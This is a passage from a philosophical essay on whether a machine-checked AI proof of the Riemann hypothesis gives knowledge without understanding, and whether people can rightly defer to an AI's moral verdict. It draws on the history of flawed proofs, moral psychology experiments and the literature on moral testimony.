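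None of this implies that people need understanding to know a theorem. Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand a proof "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true". He understated the doubts, since some experts did question the part done by hand. He also wrote that mathematics is reliable because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and that formal proofs were out of reach and mostly irrelevant "for the present". But he expected programs for writing formal proofs to become standard tools soon, so he was describing the mathematics of 1994 rather than setting a permanent condition on knowledge.

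Thurston was responding to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. They replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had described the understanding a teacher might want to give students, and had steered the discussion away from whether the published record can be trusted. Avigad (2026) is closer to Thurston. In *Mathematical Understanding*, he holds that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, which he presents as a goal beyond the justified beliefs that philosophers of mathematics have usually studied. Premise 2 is about justified belief, so it does not depend on who is right about the goal of mathematics.

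Yehuda Rav's 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* seems more threatening to the computer-proof model, because he thought that proofs, more than theorems, carry mathematical knowledge. In his main thought experiment, as Enayat describes it, a machine called PYTHIAGORA instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If people proved theorems only to find out whether they were true, they could ask the machine instead. Rav thought they would lose a great deal by giving up proofs, since proofs also contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems.

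For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof uses the fact that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Another uses squares of dots. Turning a 3-by-3 square into a 4-by-4 one takes an L-shaped border of 7 dots, and each larger square takes the next odd number of dots. Both arguments establish the theorem, but the dots make it obvious and also suggest new questions, such as how many dots turn one cube into the next. PYTHIAGORA would provide neither argument.

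But the thought experiment works only if mathematicians could learn from PYTHIAGORA that a conjecture is true. They would lack knowledge of how to do mathematics. Rav's argument therefore supports the view that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but it does not challenge premise 2. Neither does a wider group of objections to treating ordinary proofs as abbreviated formal ones. *Epistemic Value of Proof* divides these into arguments that ordinary proofs have content that formal ones lack, and arguments that the two kinds of proof have different requirements. Even if both sets of arguments are correct, a formal proof can still show that its theorem is true.

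Mathematicians also get more from the Riemann proof than they would from PYTHIAGORA, because the proof contains methods, however hard they are to find. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to versions of the hypothesis for families of number systems, though the extension still assumes three published theorems.

### Belief as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, gave an argument that does threaten premise 2. They were computer scientists criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what it should.

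They described a proof as a message. A mathematician who thinks she has one explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and then submits it to a journal. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of one theorem, the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Each new version gives people more reason to think the theorem is true. De Millo and colleagues thought that confidence in mathematics comes from this process, which suggests the following argument:

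1. People have good reason to be confident in a theorem only after other mathematicians have read, reworked and used its proof.
2. Nobody can read a long formal verification, let alone rework it.
3. So a long formal verification cannot give anyone good reason to be confident.

People would have to believe it, they wrote, "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

One example given by De Millo and colleagues counts against their own argument. American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every motive to. A third group then obtained the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof does little by itself to raise confidence in a theorem. But at least one of the two proofs had to be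 wrong, and a working proof assistant would have rejected it, while the experts who read both could not tell which it was.

The first step of the argument also overlooks that people might apply the social process to the checker. Mathematicians had reason to trust Lean when they accepted the Riemann hypothesis. They had been using it for years, and people had studied its kernel, written rival checkers, looked for ways to fool them and repaired the faults they found. De Millo and colleagues describe much the same process, but here people applied it to a program that can then check any number of proofs.

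They also doubted that anyone could build a fully automatic verifier, and predicted that if someone did, it would never verify a real-life program. Proof assistants have since verified very large proofs in mathematics. But their objection that no formal method can guarantee the step from an informal idea of what a program should do to a formal specification still holds. Nor can a formal method guarantee that a formal mathematical statement matches the informal one, which is why experts had to read the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis.

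### De Toffoli and Duede's "empty triumph"

De Toffoli and Duede, who called the Riemann result an empty triumph in the title of their essay, argue roughly as follows:

1. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true.
2. Mathematicians could share those ideas, so each of them could in principle check the proof alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.
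3. Proofs justify belief because people can understand and share them in this way.
4. Nobody can yet understand or share the ideas in the AI's proof.
5. So it does not do what a proof should, and mathematicians should not call it one.

If "empty" means empty of insight, few people would have disagreed in the first days after the release. The argument threatens premise 2 only if the third step is true of every way of justifying belief in a theorem, and the history does not show that. De Toffoli and Duede themselves explain that mathematicians can check ordinary proofs because they understand them. Checking once required that understanding, but now there is another way to do it. Similarly, sailors far from land once had to see the sun or the stars to work out their position, but a sailor with a satellite receiver can know where she is without seeing either.

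They might answer that someone who relies on a checker has to trust other people, while a reader of an ordinary proof does not. But the rules a checker applies are public and fairly few, so a suspicious mathematician could write her own checker and run it on the Riemann proof. She would then have to trust her computer, but not her colleagues.

Duede and Davey argued in 2024 that a checker whose method people understand can give them a priori knowledge of a theorem, even if no human could follow the proof. Duede's later essay may contradict this. It states that intelligibility and shareability "have been needed" for proofs to justify mathematical beliefs. If this means they were needed until there were good checkers, the two views are consistent. People could know from a machine check that the Riemann hypothesis is true while still waiting for a proof in the essay's more demanding sense. If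 it means they are still needed, the views contradict each other, and Duede would have to explain what was wrong with the 2024 argument.

In between, DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, argued that an ordinary proof does not justify its conclusion merely because some formal version exists. The formal version also has to correspond to that particular proof. This fits the Navier–Stokes case, in which Lean code could establish the theorem without showing that the paper's argument is correct. But it does not show whether Duede has changed his mind, because people who believe the Riemann hypothesis based on the Lean check are not relying on an ordinary proof.

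On the more charitable reading, which makes their position consistent, De Toffoli and Duede make a proposal about the word "proof" and a claim about what mathematicians should want. Premise 2 is compatible with both.

### Tao on digesting proofs

Others, including the Lean and Mathlib communities and the commentator Alberto Romero, accepted the check as settling whether the hypothesis is true. The day after the release, Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it seemed safe to say we now know the hypothesis is true, even without the "hows" or "whys". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many mathematicians are deeply sceptical of AI-generated solutions, but their scepticism is about whether the solutions are useful.

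Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, distinguished verifying a proof from understanding it in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that solving as many problems as possible is an inadequate goal. Pursuing it produces many wrong solutions, so people also have to verify the results. A verified solution may be one that nobody understands, so someone has to explain it clearly, and other mathematicians then have to absorb it into their own work. Finally, it should enter the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one that AI can speed up least.

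Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can explain, referee and organise them, and wants mathematicians to give more credit for that work and less for solving a problem first. His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. If no human can properly explain a proof, he would regard it as incomplete even after a formal check. By that standard the Riemann proof was incomplete when it appeared, because Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it. But Tao also holds that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence, so such a proof can be a good reason to believe the theorem even if it is incomplete in his sense.

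Tao also warns that an explanation can be too polished. When people write up a hard argument, they tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI may remove these signs, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. This could do more harm in ethics than in mathematics. If an AI wrote a short, fluent summary of its case against insect farming, readers might not notice the one premise they ought to dispute.

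People began working to understand the Riemann proof at once. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, written with Claude, that states which steps are still taken on trust, and an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki that links the argument to lines of the Lean code. So mathematicians may have had to do without understanding this proof only for a while, but that may not be true of every proof. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that mathematicians could lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. Enayat asks what will happen when AI systems increasingly build on other AI systems' results that no human has digested.

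### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Naskręcki also belonged to the working group of 16 that wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden and appeared in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to find and credit the human work behind a result, and to take full responsibility for its correctness. It says only people should receive credit. It wants mathematical organisations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues, not accept blog posts or press releases as substitutes, and hold automated results to standards that fit the risks. These might include formal verification and "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools".

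Alpöge's release met the request for a formal proof but came without a paper, and he could not yet have described all the central arguments. This departs seriously from what the working group wants, but it does not make the theorem doubtful. The declaration lists certainty and an understanding of why a theorem is true as separate things people expect from a proof, and the Lean check provides only certainty. The working group does worry that AI can produce plausible but incorrect arguments, including formal ones that fail to match what people mean, and it proposes both more checking and more explanation in response.

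### Whether understanding matters more in ethics

People can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. A common test for whether a large odd number *n* is prime does a short calculation with a smaller number, called a base. The calculation either shows that *n* is not prime or leaves the question open. De Millo and colleagues mention this test because *n* is almost certainly prime if many random bases fail to show otherwise. The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes certainty possible because it implies that if *n* is not prime, some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)² will show it. For a number with 100 digits, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases. A programmer can rely on this limit without reading the proof. Mathematicians had relied on the hypothesis in a similar way for decades. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved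 many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…" without needing to know why it is true.

Moral claims are also used to justify actions to the people they affect. Suppose a government bans insect farming because of the AI's verdict, and a farmer asks why. An official tells her that the AI has an excellent record but that nobody can follow its argument. A similar answer about the Lean check would be satisfactory if a customer asked the programmer why the prime test may stop at 106,000. The farmer has a stronger complaint, because she has lost her living and nobody has given her a reason that she could weigh or dispute.

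The seriousness of the farmer's complaint depends on which part of the AI's argument nobody can follow. If the obscure part is about insect brains and leads to the conclusion that farmed insects are in agony, the official can tell the farmer that her farm causes agony to millions of animals. She has to take this on trust, as a patient might take a diagnosis, but she can see why it would matter. If the obscure part is the moral reasoning itself, the official can't give her a reason whose importance she can see.

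According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. If what people can reasonably reject depends on reasons they can grasp, an act could not be wrong for reasons beyond all human understanding. A moral justification would then have to be one that people could understand, whereas a mathematical proof can still be a proof if nobody understands it. Moral realists would disagree, saying that if the suffering of insects matters, it matters whether or not people can understand why.

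A theorem's statement includes the conditions under which it holds, so a programmer who relies on it knows exactly when she can stop testing. An AI's verdict on insect farming comes with no such conditions, so people who do not understand the reasons for it would have to ask the AI about each new case, such as silk or honey.

These differences concern what people can do with a moral belief, and it could still be rational to hold one without understanding its grounds. Someone might believe the verdict because of the AI's record and stop eating crickets without having to justify her choice to anyone. But if she wanted her friends to stop too, she could only refer them to the AI.

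## How reliable human understanding is as a test of truth

Someone who refuses to believe a conclusion until she can follow the argument for it can still accept falsehoods that she finds convincing, and she can miss truths whose arguments she cannot follow. In November, this test would have kept her from accepting the Riemann hypothesis. Experts could make no sense of the outline in Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* columnist that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. If people also find many false arguments convincing, their failure to follow an AI's argument for a moral conclusion counts for less against that conclusion.

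### Kempe's proof and Heawood's map

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem convinced mathematicians for 11 years. The mistake is in the case of a country with five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and then tried to free a colour for it. This is hard when the neighbours use all four colours, for example blue, red, green, yellow and red, in that order around the country.

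Kempe took the blue neighbour and every country reachable from it by crossing only blue and green countries, then exchanged blue and green throughout this patch. This never gives two bordering countries the same colour. If the green neighbour lies outside the patch, the swap turns the blue neighbour green, so the middle country can be blue. He could try the same swap with blue and yellow. Both swaps fail only if a chain of blue and green countries links the blue neighbour to the green one and a chain of blue and yellow countries links it to the yellow one.

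Kempe dealt with that case by recolouring both red neighbours. The blue-green chain and the middle country together separate the first red neighbour from the yellow one. He could therefore swap red and yellow in the chain containing the first red neighbour, turning it yellow without changing the yellow neighbour. The blue-yellow chain similarly separates the second red neighbour from the green one, so he could turn the second red neighbour green. No neighbour would then be red, so the middle country could be coloured red.

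Either swap is fine by itself, but Kempe needed both. Both chains contain blue countries, so the chains can cross at one, and then they no longer keep the swaps apart. The first swap may turn a yellow country red while the second turns a neighboring green country red, which leaves two red countries sharing a border.

In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens, and in 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin found one with only 15 countries. Both maps can be coloured with four colours, so they refute Kempe's argument but not the theorem. Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. The method works there because the proof never needs two swaps at once.

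Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880, and it also lasted 11 years before Julius Petersen pointed out a gap. Perhaps few people had read either proof line by line. But Kempe's mistake is easy to miss even in a careful reading, because the simple maps a reader would sketch to test the argument don't have chains that cross.

### Errors that a whole field shares

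Voevodsky's errors survived because nobody checked them closely. The problem in the Italian school of algebraic geometry was that its members relied on the same intuitions. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their students studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They developed a strong feel for these surfaces, and their classification is still largely accepted. But their proofs often relied on what seemed evident to a trained geometer, and some of it was false. In 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface defined by an equation of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed such a surface with 65.

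Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the results of the Italian school of algebraic geometry in 1935. The work convinced him that the subject needed new foundations, and he spent much of his career building them out of algebra. So an insider who understood the arguments did recognize their weakness, but only after other insiders had been persuaded by them for decades.

In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) holds that an argument is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, which is a stricter test than one's own conviction. Kempe's flawed proof met that standard for 11 years. O'Neil was writing about Shinichi Mochizuki's announced proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers related by *a* + *b* = *c*. Mochizuki convinced some colleagues and not others. In 2018 Peter Scholze and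 Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that a crucial step had no valid proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory, so confident experts on at least one side were wrong. A journal published the proof in 2021.

### Masullo's draft

On 20 November 2026, hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had worked on for about 12 years without AI. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad, whose judgment Vakil trusted, had been checking it for months. They had planned to spend about another year on it and then have enough other people check it before publishing anything. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added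 that several people had reported problems that they had found "with the assistance of different AI models" (quoted in Torres).

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese account, describes some of the gaps in the draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The section meant to join the main pieces of the argument contained only a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter meant to derive the hypothesis was two pages long and never stated its main theorem, although the next chapter cites that theorem. One reader who went through the draft with AI tools thought that the missing step, which extends a formula from finitely many primes to all of them, was almost equivalent to the hypothesis itself. If so, a reader could follow hundreds of pages of sound preparation that didn't include the hard part of the proof.

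Masullo's case differs from Kempe's because he had not offered the draft as a finished proof. He said afterwards that it was not ready to submit or circulate and that he knew it contained many errors, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Some faults, such as an empty section, were also obvious without AI. But 财联社 also reports that readers using AI found a key calculation that may be wrong and an inference that fails, and that Masullo had described the mathematics as complete, with only text left to fill in. Conrad may already have known about these problems, but strangers using AI models took only hours to find faults in a draft that an expert had been reading for months.

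### Moral views that once seemed obvious

The evidence about moral understanding is less direct than in mathematics, because ethics has no equivalent of Heawood's map, which anyone can colour in to see that Kempe's method fails. Much of that evidence comes from history. In the 17th century the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent that she could not take back. The argument is short and easy to follow, and English law kept the rule until 1991. Philosophers have done no better on some questions. In 1797 Immanuel Kant argued that masturbation violates a person's duty to himself even more than suicide does.

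We call these views mistakes only because we trust our own moral understanding, which is the thing in question. But the filter is unreliable even if we don't assume that our own view is correct. Hale's rule seemed right to generations of lawyers and seems monstrous to most people now. If moral claims can be true or false, and the rule didn't become wrong at some point, then either those lawyers or most people today have found a false moral view obvious.

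Experiments can also show that judgments are unreliable even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and two larger groups of non-philosophers. In a typical pair, you can save five people from a runaway trolley either by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone in front of it. People who consider pushing first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order doesn't change whether either act is wrong, but it affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

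In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether wording changes people's judgments. Participants read that a disease threatens 600 people and that officials can choose a programme that saves 200 for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the safe programme. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first ran this experiment in 1981, 72% chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the effects of wording or order. Neither a forced delay for reflection nor self-reported expertise on the issues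 reduced these effects.

A short delay in an online survey is not much like the months a philosopher might spend on a paper. Researchers also choose these scenarios because people find them difficult, so the results give little reason to doubt that torturing children for fun is wrong. But people would consult an AI about difficult questions, where judgments are easiest to influence.

### Conviction without reasons, and reasons made to order

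In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two kinds of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most students said that it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many admitted that they couldn't explain their judgment but kept it anyway. Haidt and his colleagues took this to show that the students had made their judgment first and looked for reasons afterwards.

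Critics think the students had better reasons than that. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. Once the researchers set these participants aside, very few seemed dumbfounded. Daniel Jacobson had also argued that an act can be wrong because it was reckless, even if nothing bad came of it, as when someone drives home drunk and hits nobody. The critics are probably right about most of the students, who had a reason but were bad at defending it against an interviewer.

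A Swedish experiment reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) is harder to dismiss. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to mark on a paper form how far they agreed with moral statements. The researchers then used a hidden trick with glue to replace two of the statements with their opposites, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many made up coherent arguments, which they could follow perfectly well, for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

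The feeling of understanding is unreliable outside ethics too. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to write out how the devices work. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that a sentence of irrelevant brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Expertise can evidently make the feeling more reliable, at least in a field where experts regularly find out that they were wrong. Moral philosophers rarely find that out, which may be why their expertise didn't stop the order of two trolley cases from affecting their judgments.

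C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, points out that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking about something. They need some signal for when to stop, because nobody has time to investigate everything. But anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can make people stop early, at a conclusion of his choosing.

### AI that can make a conclusion convincing

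Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result is specifically about moral arguments, but giving money to a cause is at least close to acting on a moral view.

Language models can change moral judgments as well. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) noticed that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed each participant one of the two answers, and both answers shifted judgments toward the advice given. Four in five participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

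Landes and colleagues tested advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive. In another study, a model began by giving either sensible or irrelevant advice, and this made no difference to how persuasive it was later. In a third, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. So people seem to have discounted advice only when the reasons for it were absurd.

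If an AI could argue as convincingly for false moral claims as for true ones, even careful readers could not use their own conviction as a test of truth. Suppose that half the moral claims people hear are true, and that careful readers are convinced by 80% of the arguments for true claims and 20% of those for false ones. Then 80% of the claims they accept are true. Now suppose that an AI can write arguments that convince these readers of 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Then only half of the claims they accept are true, the same share as among all the claims they hear.

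An AI that argued only for claims it had good grounds to believe would lead people to more truths than that. But this would be because of the AI's judgment, and people's own sense of having understood would add almost nothing. The insect verdict is therefore fairly similar to a moral conclusion that an AI has explained beautifully, except that with the insect verdict people at least know they haven't checked the reasoning.

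### Whether anything else can find the errors

Defenders of the filter can reply that people correct mistakes in understanding by understanding better. Heawood found Kempe's error because he understood the argument better than Kempe did. The judges who abandoned Hale's rule in 1991 examined his premise about marriage and rejected it because they regarded husband and wife as equals. On this view, the errors are a reason to improve our understanding, and people who gave up on understanding would have no way to find the next error.

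In mathematics this was a good reply until recently. A modern proof assistant could have stopped Kempe at his second swap, because it would have required a proof that the fence was still intact after the first. AI models can also find faults in ordinary prose, as the readers of Masullo's draft discovered. Someone still has to confirm that a reported fault is real and decide how much it matters. De Toffoli and Duede observe that human proofs rely on the community's background understanding, which lets readers tell a harmless slip from a fatal one. But machines have started to do some of this too. ChatGPT did so in a small way when it silently repaired the wrong factorisation.

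Machines can find some errors in moral thinking as well. An AI could present a philosopher with two cases in both orders and tell her that her answers conflict, or show that a principle she defends condemns something she approves of. She could see the conflict for herself without trusting the AI about ethics. But if the AI tells her that one of her premises is false, as the judges said of Hale's, she can't check the objection by compiling it like a formal proof. She can only consider whether it convinces her, which relies on the same filter, or take the AI's word for it. The defenders may be right that people have no other filter for moral premises, but that filter could still be unreliable.

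People's poor moral understanding also weakens the case for relying on the AI instead, because the AI's record depends on that same understanding. When the imaginary AI got 990 out of 1,000 moral questions right, people decided which answers were right. If educated Englishmen had set the test in 1750, an AI would have lost marks for rejecting Hale's rule.

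## Believing moral claims on someone else's word

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app called Google Morals that nearly always answers moral questions correctly. You type in a question, and the app gives you the answer but not the reasons. Howell happily follows Google Maps around New York, but he thinks something is wrong with people who get their moral beliefs from an app, even one they know to be reliable. If he is right, someone could accept every premise of the analogy and still have a reason not to take an AI's word about insect farming.

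### Pure moral deference

Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives what has become the standard example. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking the questions through. The friend says eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

Eleanor's belief is a case of pure moral deference if she already knows the relevant non-moral facts and believes the moral claim only because her friend made it. If she had relied on her friend for facts about how pigs live on farms and then drawn her own moral conclusion, hardly anyone would object. If her friend had given reasons that convinced her, she would not be deferring, because she would keep her belief even if she stopped trusting her friend.

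Howell also asks whose values the adviser uses. A man may ask his priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they raised him well, because he values both honesty and honouring his parents and can't tell which matters more here. The priest is working with values the man already has. Howell finds it much more troubling if the man takes a new value from the priest. People who accepted the AI's verdict couldn't tell which of these they were doing, because they couldn't follow its argument. The AI might have worked out what their own views about suffering imply for a very large number of insects, or it might be relying on a value that no human has thought of.

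### Whether people who defer lack knowledge

Someone who objects to deference might mean that Eleanor doesn't know that eating meat is wrong, or that she knows it but something is morally lacking in her or in what she does. Few philosophers now deny that she can know it, and on Burge's view she may even be entitled to believe her friend by default.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several arguments that moral knowledge can't pass from one person to another. One is that it is a skill, like riding a bicycle, that nobody can pick up from a description. Some of it is, but "I should be kind, not patronising" is an ordinary statement that one person can learn from another. Another argument is that reliable advisers are too hard to find. Hills replies that this worry applies equally to a person's own judgment, so it can't explain why people think they should work out moral questions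 for themselves.

Howell adds a case in which you have lost your memory. If you found out that you used to believe your wife's name was Lanie, you would believe it again. But if you found out that you used to believe abortion was wrong, it would be strange to believe it again for that reason alone. Your past self had no motive to mislead you and was probably about as reliable as you are now, so distrust of the source can't fully explain the difference.

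### Hills on understanding

Hills thinks Eleanor can know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about similar cases.
2. Hearing that an act is wrong doesn't usually give anyone these abilities.
3. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, which requires understanding them.
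4. A virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, without going through someone else's judgment.
5. So someone who defers may do the right thing, but her action lacks moral worth and she falls short of virtue.

Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. This shopkeeper means well, but he isn't responding to what makes the act right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer.

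Howell denies that people who defer must act for the wrong reasons. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She knows this because the priest told her, but his word isn't her reason for being honest. Hills could answer that Sally still doesn't know what makes lying wrong, so that can't be her reason for telling the truth. This seems correct, but Sally's failing is fairly small.

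Even if Hills's premises are all true, her conclusion may be only a weak objection to deference. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a short reply to her, points out that deference can be less than ideal without being bad, and that people might do worse by ignoring reliable advice. In 2009 Hills called it "unacceptable" for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions themselves, but by 2013 she held that deference usually falls short of the ideal but is sometimes the best a person can do. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to copy him. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell her what to do.

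Hills also thinks it can be rational to turn down moral knowledge in order to seek understanding. Eleanor could do this, since she can understand the arguments about meat. But rejecting the AI's verdict about insects would not bring anyone closer to understanding the right answer.

### Howell on virtue

Howell thinks people who defer can lack something besides understanding. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks an app that answers moral questions whether it is bad to cause needless pain and whether to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He then works out everything else from the answers and can explain it all. Ursula can explain very little, but she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks, although Urkel understands more.

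Howell takes a virtue to be a lasting disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways that support one another. A belief from Google Morals doesn't come from the believer's virtues, and the usual feelings and motives may not accompany it. Someone may believe an expert who says that *Aida* is a great opera, yet have no wish to listen to it. Similarly, someone might believe the insect verdict and feel nothing as she eats a bag of crickets. Howell concludes that she lacks something, but he doesn't claim that she was wrong to defer.

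Hills replies that these gaps can close, and that people who judge for themselves have them too. Someone can "just see" that she ought to help the needy and not care very much, and someone who learned this from a friend can come to care. People might learn to pity crickets in agony, but if the verdict about insects rests on something humans have no concept of, it is hard to see what they would feel bad about.

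### The case for deferring

Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) denies that moral deference poses any special problem. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more towards the wedding. They know the relevant facts, but they would benefit from a yes, so they ask a friend and accept her judgment. Thinking for longer might not help, since their interest in the answer could bias that thinking too. A person may also defer to someone with more practice at recognising, say, racist remarks, just as a doctor defers to a colleague who has read more X-rays.

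Sliwa argues that deference isn't what makes the troubling cases troubling. If a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, it is alarming that he needs to ask, but since he does, it is good that he phoned. Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one friend, when an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. A collector would make the same mistake if he simply believed one expert when experts disagreed about whether his painting was a real Monet.

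Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, doubts that this leaves many cases of acceptable deference, because it is bad to need to ask if the answer is obvious, and one adviser isn't enough if it is controversial. Tom and Sara's question seems to fall in between. But Fileva also observes that it is acceptable to let a friend work out the tip just because it is convenient, but not to hand over one's moral reasoning so casually. Sliwa is probably right that moral deference is often fine, but there seems to be a presumption against it that doesn't apply to arithmetic.

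The insect question is at least as controversial as Eleanor's, but her problem was that she couldn't tell which adviser to believe. If people knew the AI was reliable about questions like this one, disagreement among humans would be a weaker reason to ignore its answer. They would still have to weigh that answer against their other evidence, as Sliwa would if a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

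David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people sometimes have a duty to defer:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. Sometimes another person is more likely to be right about a moral question.
3. Relying on that person's judgment then reduces the risk of doing wrong.
4. So people sometimes ought to defer.

Enoch's main example is about war. Whenever a war breaks out, he tends to think that his own country, Israel, is in the right, and a few weeks later he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon criticizes the war from the start. Now another war begins, and Enoch again thinks it justified while Alon condemns it, although they know the same facts. Enoch thinks that if he had the deciding vote on funding the war, he should vote against it, because other people might die if he insisted on following his own judgment. He still thinks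 there is something fishy about deferring to someone else's moral judgment. Roughly, people want a moral judgment to come with feelings about whatever makes the act wrong, such as the suffering it causes, and deference may not provide them.

The example differs from the insect case because Enoch expects to see for himself within weeks that Alon was right, so he may only be using Alon to predict his own calmer judgment. Nobody can expect to confirm the insect verdict that way. Enoch's premises don't require later confirmation, but they are about what to do. Someone could give up crickets to reduce her risk of doing wrong while remaining unsure whether the AI was right.

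### When other people bear the cost

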